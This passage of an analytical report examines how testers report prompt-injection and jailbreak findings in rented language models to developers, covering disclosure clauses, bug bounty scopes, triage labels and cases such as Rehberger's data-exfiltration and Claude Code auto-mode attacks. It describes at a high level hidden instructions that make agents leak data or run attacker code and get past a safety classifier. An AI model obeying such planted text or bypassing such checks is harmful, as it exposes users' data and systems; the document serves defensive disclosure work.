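> If the tester can reproduce a fault by calling the rented model directly, the tester will report it in confidence to the model's developer. The report will leave out the retailer's name, its customers' data and its system prompt. The retailer may check the report before the tester sends it. The tester will do so once the retailer has repaired the application, or after 30 days, whichever comes first. The retailer and the tester allow the developer to use the report, including the text of the attack, to test and train its models.

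A lawyer would want to add to this sketch. The word "will" matters because a tester who is only allowed to report a fault will often be too busy with the next client to do it. Thirty days should be enough for many repairs, since Cobalt's clients took an average of 19 days to fix the serious language-model findings that they did fix. A retailer that expects to need longer could ask for more time, but without any deadline, a finding that it never repairs would stay confidential forever.

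Permission to train has to come from both the client and the tester. Under Cobalt's contract, the client owns the findings, but Cobalt keeps the rights to its techniques and methods, and the client can't license the report to others. The retailer alone therefore probably couldn't let a developer train on the tester's attack. Without permission from both, the developer might reproduce the fault and still hesitate to put the text of the attack into training material.

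For the support assistant, the tester would send the hidden paragraph and the test details without the retailer's name or system prompt. The order records were dummies, so there are no customer details to remove. If the attack works only with the retailer's system prompt, the clause as written doesn't cover it. The tester could try a short stand-in prompt for an imaginary shop and, if the attack still works, send the stand-in instead.

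## Disclosure policies and bug bounties

If the retailer signs a clause like this one, the tester will have a report to send to the model's developer. The software industry's established procedure for such reports is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the responsible company privately, the company fixes the fault, and the details become public afterwards. Many companies also have a bug bounty, a standing offer to pay outsiders for reports within a stated scope.

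### How coordinated disclosure works

OpenAI's policy on CVE numbers, which identify faults in a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, describes how the company handles reports (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report within three business days. Its security team then checks that the fault is real and judges how serious it is. OpenAI keeps the report confidential while the team works on a repair, and asks the finder to do the same. Once the fault is repaired, they agree on when to publish. OpenAI generally gives a CVE number to important faults in software that it distributes, but not to faults on its own servers.

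A company could accept a report and then do nothing, so finders often set a deadline after which they publish anyway. Anthropic, which reports faults in other people's software, has been giving 90 days. For reports it sends from January 2027, it will give 30 days for serious faults and 45 for the rest, according to Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*. Anthropic's explanation is that the old deadlines assumed repairs at human speed and little chance of anyone else finding the same fault, and that AI has undone both assumptions. (These deadlines don't apply to reports about Anthropic's own models.)

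The disclosure procedure suits a distinct bug with one owner who can patch it before a deadline. A model's tendency to follow hidden instructions is hard to isolate as a single bug, assign to one owner, or patch in time.

In ordinary software, a bug usually sits in particular lines of code, so two people who report the same lines have found the same bug. But a tester could reword a hidden prompt injection in thousands of ways, and it's unclear whether those versions count as one fault or thousands. This affects who gets paid, because Anthropic's bounty policy pays once for several vulnerabilities with the same underlying cause. A strict reading of such a rule would let a developer pay for prompt injection only once.

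A software patch can usually fix a vulnerability completely. But retraining might only cut a support assistant's leak rate from 60% to 5%, and someone then has to decide whether that counts as fixed.

Thirty days may be enough to change some code, but probably not to retrain a model and get deployers to switch to it. If the tester publishes on day 30, attackers get a text that still works on every application running the old model. Anthropic's new rules allow for slow repairs. Zorz reports that Anthropic will agree a timetable with the company concerned when only a change to an internet standard can fix a flaw. A weakness in a model is more like those flaws than like an ordinary bug.

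Ownership is also split between the retailer and the developer, so each can tell the tester to write to the other.

OpenAI avoids these difficulties by excluding jailbreaks, hallucinations (false statements a model makes up) and similar behaviour from its CVE policy. It asks people to report them through other channels.

### What 264 companies' policies cover

Three researchers at the University of Edinburgh read the policies of 264 AI companies to find out how common such exclusions are (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025, *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*). Their sample, taken from product lists kept by the market research firm Gartner, covers model developers, sellers of AI applications and makers of machine-learning tools. It leaves out companies that only put a chatbot on their website, like the retailer.

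The researchers searched bounty platforms, company websites and the standard files where sites list a security contact. They found 168 policies or contact pages, picked out the passages on AI and sorted them by theme. They also compared archived versions to see when companies changed their rules.

Of the 264 companies, 96 (36%) had no reporting channel, and 48 (18%) mentioned AI faults in their policies. Among companies that provide models, only 8% had no channel and 48% mentioned AI faults, so a tester is more likely to find a reporting channel at a developer than at a deployer.

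The study also counted how often the policies accepted or excluded each kind of fault:

| Kind of fault | Accepted | Accepted or excluded | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 9 | 100% |
| Copying the model through its answers | 9 | 10 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 14 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 22 | 45% |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 11 | 27% |
| Hallucination | 1 | 7 | 14% |

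(The paper's introduction gives 17% for hallucination, but its own counts come to 14%.)

The 71% acceptance rate for reports of prompt injection is 10 acceptances out of 14 mentions, not a share of all the AI companies in the sample. Ten companies would be under 4% of that sample. More companies would probably act on such a report, because a company can accept one under its general rules. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, has patched a prompt injection that let attackers run their own code, even though its policy doesn't mention AI.

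Policies are most likely to cover faults defined by the damage, such as one customer reading another's data, and less likely to cover faults defined by the attacker's trick or by what the model wrote. The support-assistant tester would therefore do better to report the finding as unauthorised access to a customer's order. However, that description also suggests fixing the retailer's permissions, which doesn't help anyone who wants to change how the model is trained.

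Piao and colleagues sorted the companies into three profiles:

- **Proactive (46 companies).** They explain how to report at least some AI faults. Nine of them, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, give detailed rules. Another 29 add AI products or faults to their ordinary lists, and eight, including OpenAI at the time, accept AI reports only through an unpaid side channel.
- **Silent (115 companies).** They have a way to report faults but haven't updated their rules for AI.
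- **Restrictive (103 companies).** This group consists of the 96 without a channel and seven that refuse AI reports outright.

(The 46 proactive companies and the seven that refuse make 53, more than the 48 whose policies mention AI. The paper doesn't explain the difference, which is too small to affect the picture.)

Among companies that excluded some AI faults, eight said the faults had no demonstrable impact, and seven said the model was behaving as expected. Five said such faults were hard to reproduce, and four accepted them as low risks. Only two, including OpenAI, said they couldn't patch them. The difficulty of repairing a model is therefore among the least common reasons in the policies, though it seems the best one for excluding these faults.

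The researchers also compared the policies with 320 incidents from a public database (one passage of the paper says 319). The incidents occurred up to the end of 2024 and involved 47 of the companies. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of companies accepted reports of such problems. Another 29% involved security attacks or models that lacked ability or robustness, which are problems much closer to what the policies cover.

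The mismatch is real but may be smaller than it looks. The database relies on press reports and public submissions, and a chatbot that insults someone makes a better news story than a leak that a company quietly fixed. Piao and colleagues point out this bias. They argue that companies should at least track content complaints, not that they should accept every one as a vulnerability.

### What the large developers pay for

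OpenAI launched its security bounty in April 2023 and excluded what its models write. Its policy, as quoted by Piao and colleagues, says that model problems are "not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly". OpenAI has since raised its rewards for ordinary security faults, increasing the maximum from $20,000 to $100,000 in 2025, according to ITPro's *OpenAI announces five-fold increase in bug bounty reward*. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the company more than quadrupled the typical reward for most grades of finding, and that the best findings can now earn up to $172,000 with bonuses.

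In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced a second public programme, the Safety Bug Bounty, for harms that don't count as security vulnerabilities. It accepts attacks in which someone else's text hijacks a user's agent and makes it leak information or do something harmful, if the attack works at least 50% of the time. Jailbreaks remain excluded. Quinn reported for the news site Digit that the top reward is $7,500. The security programme's top reward is about 13 times as high, before bonuses.

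The 50% rule saves OpenAI's staff a lot of work. They have a 94% chance of seeing an attack that works half the time succeed within four tries, but they would need 22 tries for a 90% chance of seeing one that works one time in ten. Yet an attacker who sends that weaker attack to 1,000 agents would still hijack about 100 of them. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the threshold far too high, since the right attack can do great damage even if it rarely works. That seems correct for severe harms. The rule also excludes useful training material, because a model that fails to resist an attack one time in ten has a weakness that more training might reduce.

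OpenAI may also pay for faults that aren't on its list if they create a direct path to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". The second condition favours faults that OpenAI can fix outside the model, for example by requiring the user to confirm before an agent sends an email, since retraining a model is hardly a discrete step.

The programme seems to have paid very little. According to the forum post, it had been running since July 2025 but had rewarded only six reports by some time in 2026, and its average payment over the previous three months was $250, the minimum. The most likely explanation, according to the post, is that OpenAI's products are robust, but it may also be that few people know about the programme or that OpenAI applies the rules narrowly to save money. OpenAI doesn't publish which reports it accepts and why, so outsiders can't tell which explanation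 is right.

OpenAI pays for some jailbreaks through a private programme. In July 2026, it turned a temporary biology bounty into a continuing programme and doubled the top reward to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). To win that reward, a participant needs a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats the model's safeguards across a whole set of dangerous biology questions. Participants have to apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement.

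Anthropic has run similar programmes, offering up to $15,000 in 2024 (*Model safety bug bounty*) and up to $25,000 in 2025 (*Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*). The forum post gives $35,000 for a more recent one. Participants in the 2025 programme attacked Constitutional Classifiers, which are filters that run alongside the model. A successful attack on these is more likely to lead to better filters than to changes in the model's training.

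Anthropic's public bug bounty, run through HackerOne, covers infrastructure and code. The May 2026 version of its policy excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations, and gives a separate model-safety email address for them. Anthropic promises to acknowledge security reports within three business days, but states no response time or payment for reports sent to the model-safety address.

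Google opened a dedicated programme for AI faults in October 2025. The top reward is $20,000, or $30,000 for an exceptionally good report, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. Google pays nothing for a prompt injection alone, but may pay $20,000 for an attack that uses one to change a victim's account or leak their data. Both this article and SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* are therefore misleading when they say that prompt injections are excluded. Google's older rules were much the same (Google, 2023). They accepted injections that the victim couldn't see and that changed the victim's account, but excluded jailbreaks in a user's own session.

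Microsoft publishes a severity scale for AI faults. It rates a prompt injection as "critical" if the attacker can steal another user's data, or act with that user's privileges, without the victim doing anything. If the victim has to click something first, the rating drops to "important". Microsoft also investigates some harmful content, such as weapons instructions that aren't readily available elsewhere, but doesn't give content faults a severity rating.

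| Programme | Covers | Excludes | Top reward | Access and secrecy | Where excluded reports go |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, security | Faults in software and systems | Model behaviour | $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses | Public; details stay private until repair | Safety bounty or other safety channels |
| OpenAI, safety | Hijacked agents and other product abuse | Jailbreaks | $7,500 | Public; no list of accepted reports | Private campaigns, when OpenAI runs them |
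| OpenAI, biology | Universal jailbreaks | Everything else | $50,000 | By application, with a non-disclosure agreement | The two public programmes |
| Google, AI | Changed accounts, leaked data, stolen models | Jailbreaks and content | $20,000, or $30,000 with multipliers | Public | Feedback button in the product |
| Anthropic, HackerOne | Faults in infrastructure and code | Model content and responses | Varies; $100 for some minor reports | Public; no disclosure without written confirmation | Model-safety email address |
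| Anthropic, jailbreaks | Universal jailbreaks | Everything else | $35,000 | By application or invitation, with a non-disclosure agreement | HackerOne programme or model-safety address |
| Microsoft, severity scale | Security faults by impact, and some content | Extraction of system prompts, among others | The scale sets no rewards | Public | Product reporting tools for child abuse material |

The support assistant's leak doesn't fit any of these programmes well. If the retailer had rented an OpenAI model, the attack would resemble the agent hijacking in the Safety Bug Bounty, but that programme is for OpenAI's own products, as Google's is for Google's. Anthropic's policy has no instructions for a prompt injection in someone else's application, so the tester would probably write to the model-safety address, with no assurance of a reply. A tester may earn nothing for reporting a fault in a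 deployer's product, even if the same weakness in the same model could earn thousands of dollars when found in the developer's own product.

Piao and colleagues recommend that companies that offer AI applications either forward relevant reports to the model's provider or say publicly which models they use and where to report faults in them. Either would have helped the tester, who knows which model the retailer uses only because the retailer was the client. An outsider who found the same leak might not know which developer to report it to.

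### Google's reason for leaving content out

In *How we're securing the AI frontier*, Google security executives Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) say that content problems should be reported inside the product rather than through the bug bounty, because in-product feedback captures details such as the model version and the user's context. Google's safety teams need these details to diagnose the behaviour and carry out "long-term, model-wide safety training". This is a way for an outside report to change the model, but Kotsovinos and Flynn give no example of a report that did.

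There is a good case for collecting model failures through user feedback rather than bounties. A training team learns little from one strange answer, but it can use thousands of complaints to see which failures are common and whether a new version has made them rarer. A bounty rewards single finds, and paying for each jailbreak encourages people to mass-produce them, as AI Village learned with its $50 awards at DEF CON. A feedback button also sends the real conversation, which a bounty report may only paraphrase.

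But the arrangement favors the findings least likely to require retraining. Someone who reports a permission flaw gets a case number, an investigation and perhaps $20,000, while someone who reports that the model can be persuaded to break its rules gets a feedback form, even though retraining might improve that behavior. Google's announcement doesn't promise people who report the second kind of problem payment or a reply. Piao and colleagues found that none of the eight companies with side channels paid for reports sent that way. There have been exceptions. According to the forum post, Anthropic had a public form for universal jailbreaks in 2025 and promised to contact people within seven days if their submission succeeded, though it didn't explicitly offer to pay them.

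The lack of pay is probably one reason training teams get many single examples from ordinary users but few careful studies from outside. Few professional testers will spend days on a detailed report to submit through a form when they may never get a reply, and a feedback button attached to one conversation is a poor way to send the results.

Contests and the developers' own red teams can fill some of that gap. Gray Swan, an AI security company, relaunched its contest in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes for ways to jailbreak leading companies' models (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). That is a substantial sum for a class of fault that most public bounties exclude. However, contestants attack targets the organiser sets up, so a contest is of little use to a tester who finds a fault in a client's application.

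When a retailer builds a support assistant on another company's model, customers use the retailer's chat window, which has no feedback button that reaches the model's developer. If the model insults a customer or invents a refund policy, the complaint goes to the retailer, which can change its system prompt and close the ticket without telling the developer.

### Safe harbour and broader programmes

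Reporting can also carry legal risks. A developer's terms may forbid attacks on its models, and a researcher who makes thousands of attempts may look like a criminal. A safe harbour is a company's promise not to punish people who test its systems in good faith. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor, Klyman and colleagues (2024) asked AI developers for protection against lawsuits and account suspensions. Suspension may be the more immediate worry, because a researcher without an account can't finish the tests.

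Many policies now offer researchers some protection. Piao and colleagues found safe-harbour terms in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI, compared with 18% of those that didn't. These promises can be narrow, though. Anthropic says it won't take legal action over research that follows its policy in good faith, but it alone decides what counts as good faith, and it doesn't promise to leave the researcher's account open. The policy also describes good-faith research as a search for vulnerabilities while excluding jailbreaks from the programme, so it's unclear whether the promise covers jailbreak tests.

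Anthropic's conditions would also stop the support-assistant tester from warning other retailers that rent the same model, because researchers mustn't tell any third party about a fault until Anthropic confirms in writing that they may. The tester could still report a similar weakness to another developer. They would have to declare that they are the rightful author of the work and give Anthropic full rights to use the report to address vulnerabilities. Those rights probably cover training on the attack. But under a contract like Cobalt's, the client owns the findings, so the tester should get the retailer's permission before accepting those terms.

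*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman, Appel and colleagues, 2025) goes further. It proposes that developers run disclosure programmes for a broad range of flaws, with standard report forms, clear rules for researchers and a safe harbour. It also calls for a way to pass reports on to other companies whose systems have the same flaw. Such a programme could accept the support-assistant report as it stands. The tester wouldn't have to present the flaw as a software bug or show that it occurs in one of the developer's own products.

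One objection to accepting every kind of flaw is the staff time needed to check reports. AI tools make it easy to produce plausible but worthless vulnerability reports, and companies already struggle with them. Google changed its Android and Chrome bounties to reward quality over volume after a surge of submissions, according to ThaiCERT's *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Strategy, Raises Android Rewards to $1.5 Million* (2026). *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem* (Garland, 2026) reports that by October 2026 Google had frozen its bounty for open-source software amid a flood of such reports. If one report in 20 is useful and each takes half an hour to check, the developer spends ten hours of staff time per useful report. A programme that accepts every kind of flaw would probably get a smaller share of useful reports, because anyone can get a chatbot to write something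 objectionable.

Developers could accept a broad range of reports, acknowledge most of them automatically, and pay only people who show a systematic weakness, as AI Village eventually did. The forum post suggests that a language model could grade submissions, which would be cheap but might reward reports written to score well. It also suggests that developers study whether their safety bounties help, since the effect may be negligible. The results would be useful before anyone spends much on a broader programme.

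A harder objection is that nobody has a good way to rate how severe a model's weakness is. Security teams rate a fault by what an attacker can do with it, and they use the rating to decide what to repair first and how much to pay. On Microsoft's scale, the support assistant's leak would probably be critical, since an attacker gets another customer's data without the victim clicking anything. Once the retailer narrows the lookup, the rating drops sharply, although the model hasn't changed. To rate the weakness, a developer that rents the model to thousands of companies would need to know how many of them have given it a similar lookup and an email tool, and it can't learn that from the tester's report.

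## How a developer sorts incoming reports

Suppose the tester writes to the developer anyway, with a full report and the retailer's permission. Someone at the developer, or at a bounty platform that works for it, must then triage the report. They close many reports at this stage with a short label. The table shows how the usual triage questions apply to the support-assistant finding. Companies ask them in different orders, but they often check scope early because it takes only a minute.

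| Step | Question | Label that can end the report | Danger for the support-assistant finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate | Does the developer already know? | "Duplicate", "known issue" | Hidden instructions are a familiar weakness |
| Reproduction | Can staff make it happen again? | "Not reproducible" | The attack fails 8 times in 20 |
| Scope | Does the programme accept this kind of fault? | "Model safety issue", "working as designed" | The model misbehaved, and in another company's product |
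| Severity | How much damage could it do? | "No security impact" | Once the retailer narrows the lookup, this leak stops |
| Team | Who can repair it? | "Please use another channel" | The retailer and the developer can each do part of the work |

### Duplicates and known issues

On 3 April 2026 the security researcher Aonan Guan reported a way around the network restrictions in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and Anthropic marked the report as a duplicate. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass*, Anthropic said its own team had already found the fault, put a fix into public code on 27 March and released it on 31 March. Guan, who dates the fix to a slightly later version, objected that Anthropic hadn't given the fault a CVE number or mentioned it in the release notes, so users couldn't know that it had been possible to bypass their restrictions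 since October 2025.

Going by Anthropic's dates, the label was fair, and outsiders can check when the fix was made because the code is public. A tester who is told "we already train against that" has no similar public record to check.

Labeling a report as a duplicate also does more harm when the fix is training. One good example of a fault is enough to patch code, but a training team wants many different examples, since a model trained only to ignore instructions hidden in white text in support tickets may still obey instructions in a grey footnote on an invoice. A developer that closes the tenth report of hidden instructions as a duplicate saves a bounty payment but may lose a useful training example, unless somebody keeps the text of the attack.

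"Known issue" usually means the developer knows about the weakness and is tolerating it for now. Nearly any prompt injection could get this label. For example, Anthropic had already warned in its documentation for one Claude feature that attackers could trick Claude into sending them information. It advised users to watch Claude, stop it if it used data unexpectedly, and report problems with the thumbs-down button.

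### Reproducing an attack when the queue is full

The person doing triage next tries the attack, which can easily fail if it works only some of the time. In October 2025, Johann Rehberger, who has spent years testing AI agents, tried an attack on Claude that worked the first time, when he wasn't recording. Claude then refused it for a long while, until he reworked it. Anyone testing a version in between would reasonably have concluded that there was no fault.

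More attempts would help, but they take time, and triage teams had less of it in 2026. In July, Hale (2026) reported in *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* that GitHub, which hosts software projects, had split its bounty into a public and a private scheme after a flood of machine-written reports. In August, Ticong (2026) reported in *Apple Caps Bug-Bounty Reports After AI Slop Flood* that Apple had capped open reports because unvalidated AI findings were filling its review queue. Both companies' bounties mainly cover ordinary software, but people can use the same tools to write reports about models.

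Worthless reports take especially long to rule out when attacks are unreliable. Suppose the developer's staff try each reported attack up to five times and stop at the first success. The attack on the support assistant, which works 60% of the time, takes them 1.65 attempts on average, while an invented attack always takes all five. If one report in 20 is genuine, staff make about 97 attempts for each genuine finding, compared with 20 for software bugs that either work the first time or don't work at all. They would still have a 59% chance of missing an attack that works one time in ten.

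A cap on open reports could make this worse. A finding that needs 200 runs to confirm stays open longer than one that needs a single run, so a researcher limited to a certain number of open reports would do better to submit bugs that reproduce quickly and reliably. A private scheme eases the problem for its members, because staff who know and trust a researcher can justify more attempts. But private schemes usually work by invitation, so they don't help a pentester who has one finding from one client and no history with the developer.

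Apple and GitHub still had good reason to act, because when most of the reports in a queue are invented, the genuine ones wait longer and users stay exposed in the meantime.

A table of success rates from the support-assistant tester is no longer enough, because a chatbot can invent a convincing one in seconds. A script that sets up the test and runs the attack 200 times is more persuasive, because the developer can run it without much staff time. The developer should run it somewhere isolated, since a stranger's script could be an attack. The tester could write such a script fairly easily, provided the attack also works when the model is called directly.

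### The October 2025 report

On 25 October 2025 Rehberger reported to Anthropic, through HackerOne, that instructions planted in a document could make Claude send a user's private data to an attacker. Anthropic closed the report an hour later. According to *Claude Pirate*, a post on Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, the reply called the problem "explicitly out of scope" and said it counted as a model safety issue. Rehberger published his account, and on 30 October he added that Anthropic had said that such data-theft vulnerabilities were in scope, that it should not have closed the report, and that it would work on what it called a process hiccup. SecurityWeek's *Claude AI APIs Can Be Abused for Data Exfiltration* gives the same sequence, with Anthropic's correction coming after publication.

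The first decision was wrong by Anthropic's own account, but the mistake is understandable. The bounty excludes what the model writes, and this attack depended on the model following text it should have ignored. A reviewer with a long queue could read "prompt injection", find the exclusion and move on to the next report. An hour is also very little time to reproduce an attack that its author had struggled to repeat.

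Rehberger objected that the default network settings let the data out. "Safety protects you from accidents. Security protects you from adversaries," he wrote. He suggested that the software around Claude should let it communicate only with the logged-in user's account, which would block this route even if the model always obeyed the attacker.

Rehberger's argument is good, but winning it didn't bring the finding any closer to training. Accepting the report as a security vulnerability points to a fix in the network rules. The report could in principle have gone to people who work on the model when it was closed as a model safety issue, but someone would still have had to send it to them, and Rehberger describes only the ticket being closed.

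It isn't clear whether publication caused the reversal. Anthropic may have caught the mistake in an ordinary review, and five days is a reasonable time to correct one. We also can't tell from one error how often such errors occur. But Rehberger could appeal to a large public audience, while the support-assistant tester works under a confidentiality clause and might have to accept the first answer.

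### The August 2026 report

Claude Code used to ask users for approval before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) put the approval rate at 93% in March and warned that people stop paying attention after enough requests. In auto mode, a classifier that judges each action does most of this checking instead. Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team subscribers from 14 August.

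Twelve days later, in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, Rehberger (writing as wunderwuzzi, 2026) described an attack in which a request to summarise a web page led Claude Code to run an attacker's code on the user's computer. He tried three variants five times each. Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that they succeeded three, three and four times, or 10 times out of 15. If the variants are treated as one attack, the exact 95% confidence interval for the success rate is 38% to 88%. Rehberger calls the sample small.

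Anthropic told the researcher that the behaviour was working as designed. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* quotes his paraphrase of Anthropic's reply, which was that auto mode is a convenience feature with a best-effort classifier and doesn't guarantee security.

Anthropic had already given much of its argument for this answer when Rehberger published. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (7 August 2026), it wrote that auto mode "does not eliminate risk" and still recommended that people review high-stakes changes themselves. It also compared the classifier with the tired human reviewer it replaces. In a study Anthropic commissioned, 1,053 paid testers worked through a coding session in which one approval request had been replaced with a plainly dangerous command. The testers stopped the command 13.6% of the time, while the classifier stopped 89% of the same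 commands. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

By that comparison, auto mode can be a large improvement and still miss attacks. If Anthropic treated every miss as a vulnerability, it would have a duty to the public to fix each one, even though the system will always miss some. The study is a limited defence in this case, because the testers weren't working on their own projects and the planted commands were clearly dangerous, whereas each step in Rehberger's attack looked harmless.

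Researchers can reply that Anthropic encouraged people to expect more. The August announcement also reported that none of 720 injection attempts had succeeded against its latest models in auto mode. Willison (2026) wrote that Anthropic was putting a lot of faith in the feature. In another post, he quoted a remark on Twitter that the announcement should have been called "defeating the lethal trifecta". "Lethal trifecta" is Willison's term for an agent that can read private data, is exposed to untrusted text and can send information out. A user who had read all this might understandably miss the sentence about remaining risk.

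The 720 failures and Rehberger's ten successes are consistent with each other. Trajectory Labs, the company that ran the evaluation, tried 72 scenarios ten times each, using attacks it had tuned against an older Claude model. If repeated runs of one scenario tend to end the same way, the effective sample size is closer to 72 than to 720, and no successes in 72 is compatible with a true success rate of up to 5% on scenarios like those tested. Rehberger designed his attack for the specific system he was targeting, as a determined attacker would.

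Rehberger also agrees with much of Anthropic's answer. He doesn't think the classifier should be the boundary, and tells people to run agents in isolation with limited network access. Both sides accept that the classifier can fail, and they disagree largely about what follows from that.

"Working as designed" doesn't seem to describe everything he found. Claude made a poor decision and the classifier allowed it. In a few runs, Claude noticed the malicious process and tried to stop it, but the classifier blocked the attempt, presumably not by design. A developer could reasonably say that it never promised to stop the attack and still open a ticket for the blocked clean-up.

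The attack's category was uncertain too. Willison first treated it as prompt injection, then accepted a reader's point that Claude had never followed instructions from the website. The distinction affects training, because teaching a model to ignore planted instructions would do little against an attack that contains none. The model would need to learn to be more careful when working with a stranger's files.

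Anthropic did use very similar findings when it had commissioned them. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic a set that had succeeded. Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it protects. Apollo then retested it on those attacks and on others that Anthropic had never seen, and the miss rate across both sets fell from 12% to 7%. Rehberger's attack might have been just as useful. Anthropic may have used it even after closing the bounty report, but it hasn't published anything to suggest that it did. By Anthropic's account, even Apollo's findings changed the classifier and not Claude's training.

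Developers may respond more favorably to reports about a boundary they have committed to enforcing. CodeAnt AI reported a flaw in Claude Code's sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits what the agent's commands can touch. Anthropic validated the report, paid a bounty and rated the flaw 7.7, a high score on CVSS, the industry's ten-point severity scale. Escaping a sandbox breaks a definite rule about which files a command may change. Bypassing a best-effort classifier may harm the user's computer just as much without breaking such a rule.

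### The Model Context Protocol dispute

A developer can also decline to change ordinary code that it controls. Anthropic created the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting AI agents to tools and data. In April 2026, OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* described a default in Anthropic's official MCP software kits that could let an attacker run commands on other companies' machines. OX, which sells code-security tools, estimated that up to 200,000 installations were vulnerable. It repeatedly asked Anthropic to change the kits to run only commands from an approved list, or only those declared in advance. Anthropic called the behaviour "expected", declined to change it, and did not object when OX said it would publish.

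According to OX, part of Anthropic's reasoning was that the default is secure and that whoever builds on the kits is responsible for checking what goes into them. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector* quotes Anthropic as telling OX that it didn't consider this a valid vulnerability because the user has to explicitly permit the file change the attack requires. Anthropic later updated its guidance to urge caution with this kind of connection. LangChain, whose software OX had also examined, likewise said the behaviour was expected.

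The argument that the user gave permission works fairly well for coding tools. OX lists five as vulnerable, including Claude Code, and found only one, Windsurf, that an attacker could exploit without the user doing anything. The argument is weaker for web services that let a stranger fill in the settings, because only the attacker gives permission. There, Anthropic has to rely on its view that the service's builder should have checked the input. That view is defensible, since this part of MCP is meant to start programs, and a strict list of allowed programs could break legitimate uses. Jake Moore of the security company ESET told ITPro that Anthropic's refusal suggested a fix might not be easy without losing functionality, though he found that more worrying.

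OX answered that "developers are not security engineers", and that nobody can expect tens of thousands of them to find and fix the same flaw separately. Its own list gives this some support, since OX marked three of the ten affected products with CVE numbers as patched when it published. Others may have been patched since, but one change to the kits could have reached most of them at once.

OX had proposed a specific code change that didn't involve training a model. If a developer can close a report like that as "expected behaviour", it can more easily close one that asks for retraining. The support assistant's developer could make the same argument as Anthropic, because the retailer chose to let the assistant read every order. The tester could respond as OX did, since thousands of other companies rent the model and some will make the same choice.

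### Which team gets the report

Developers publish little about how their security, safety and training teams divide the work. Most of what outsiders know comes from the separate channels developers offer for reporting security faults and model behaviour. None of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lets outsiders write directly to the people who train the models.

Developers have sensible reasons to keep security and training teams separate. A security engineer can close a leaking connection today, while a training team works towards the next model. Few people are good at both jobs, and a training team that read every raw report would have little time for anything else.

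Findings that need several repairs are harder to sort. According to wunderwuzzi, Boris Cherny of Anthropic described Claude Code's protection against injection as a combination of model training, probes that scan incoming text and a classifier that checks intent. A successful injection has got past all three, so a report of it could help whoever maintains each one. If triage gives the ticket to one owner, that owner can improve one layer, confirm that the attack no longer works and close the ticket. The severity score doesn't help the other owners much, because CVSS measures the difficulty of an attack only coarsely and doesn't distinguish a model that fails one time in ten from one that fails nine times in ten.

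Outside reporters also run into the gap between companies. The Security Boulevard opinion piece *We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI* complains that AI vendors "almost universally" told the author's company that its findings weren't their problem. It says the vendors took responsibility for the security of the model itself but treated prompt injection, browser faults and user error as out of scope. The piece describes the company's own reports and doesn't name the vendors or quote their replies in full, so it's hard to judge how fair the replies were. In October 2025, Anthropic initially rejected Rehberger's report for the opposite reason, that his finding was about the model.

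The piece proposes copying cloud computing, where the provider secures the infrastructure and the customer secures what it builds there. A company that builds an agent on a rented model would be responsible for the agent's design and data flows, and the provider for the infrastructure, the platform's safeguards and "model integrity". This would make the retailer responsible for the lookup. The proposal doesn't settle whether a model that follows instructions in hidden text lacks integrity, which is the question the tester needs answered.

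### Transluce's alternative

A developer could keep the distinction between security and behaviour without rejecting reports on that basis. Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, provides an example from the reporter's side. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, published in August 2026, sets out when Transluce will warn a developer about a flaw before telling the public.

Transluce calls something a security vulnerability if people widely agree that it is undesirable, malicious actors could soon use it to do concrete harm, and a specific, feasible technical fix exists. The category includes a few severe safeguard failures, such as universal jailbreaks. Transluce generally tells the developer first and publishes within 60 days, unless both agree to wait longer and the developer is honestly trying to fix the problem.

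Most problems with how models behave are classed as behavioural flaws, such as deception or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For these, Transluce decides case by case whether to give the developer advance notice. It considers whether a fix exists or the problem is still an open research question, whether the developer is likely to fix the flaw during the notice period, and whether secrecy would protect the public. If nobody can fix a flaw soon, keeping it secret achieves little, and publishing it may help people choose a safer product.

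Under these rules, classifying a report as a "behavioural flaw" changes its timetable but doesn't close it. A developer that now closes tickets as model safety issues could similarly keep them open, tell reporters which team has them, and run the attacks again on the next model. This would take more staff time than closing the tickets, but much less than promising a repair in 30 days.

The retailer has a specific, feasible fix for the support assistant's leak, the narrower lookup, so for the retailer the leak is plainly a security vulnerability. The developer can only make the model less likely to obey hidden text, so for the developer the same finding may count as a behavioural flaw. Developers could object that case-by-case notice leaves them unsure whether they will get any warning, and that publishing a working injection exposes deployers who can't change models quickly. Transluce does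 consider whether publicity would help attackers, and it may hold back some attack texts, partly so it can later check whether a repair works beyond the published examples.

When Transluce believes a security vulnerability may affect other AI systems, it may also warn their developers. The support assistant's tester has so far written to only one developer, though the same hidden paragraph might also work on a rival's model.

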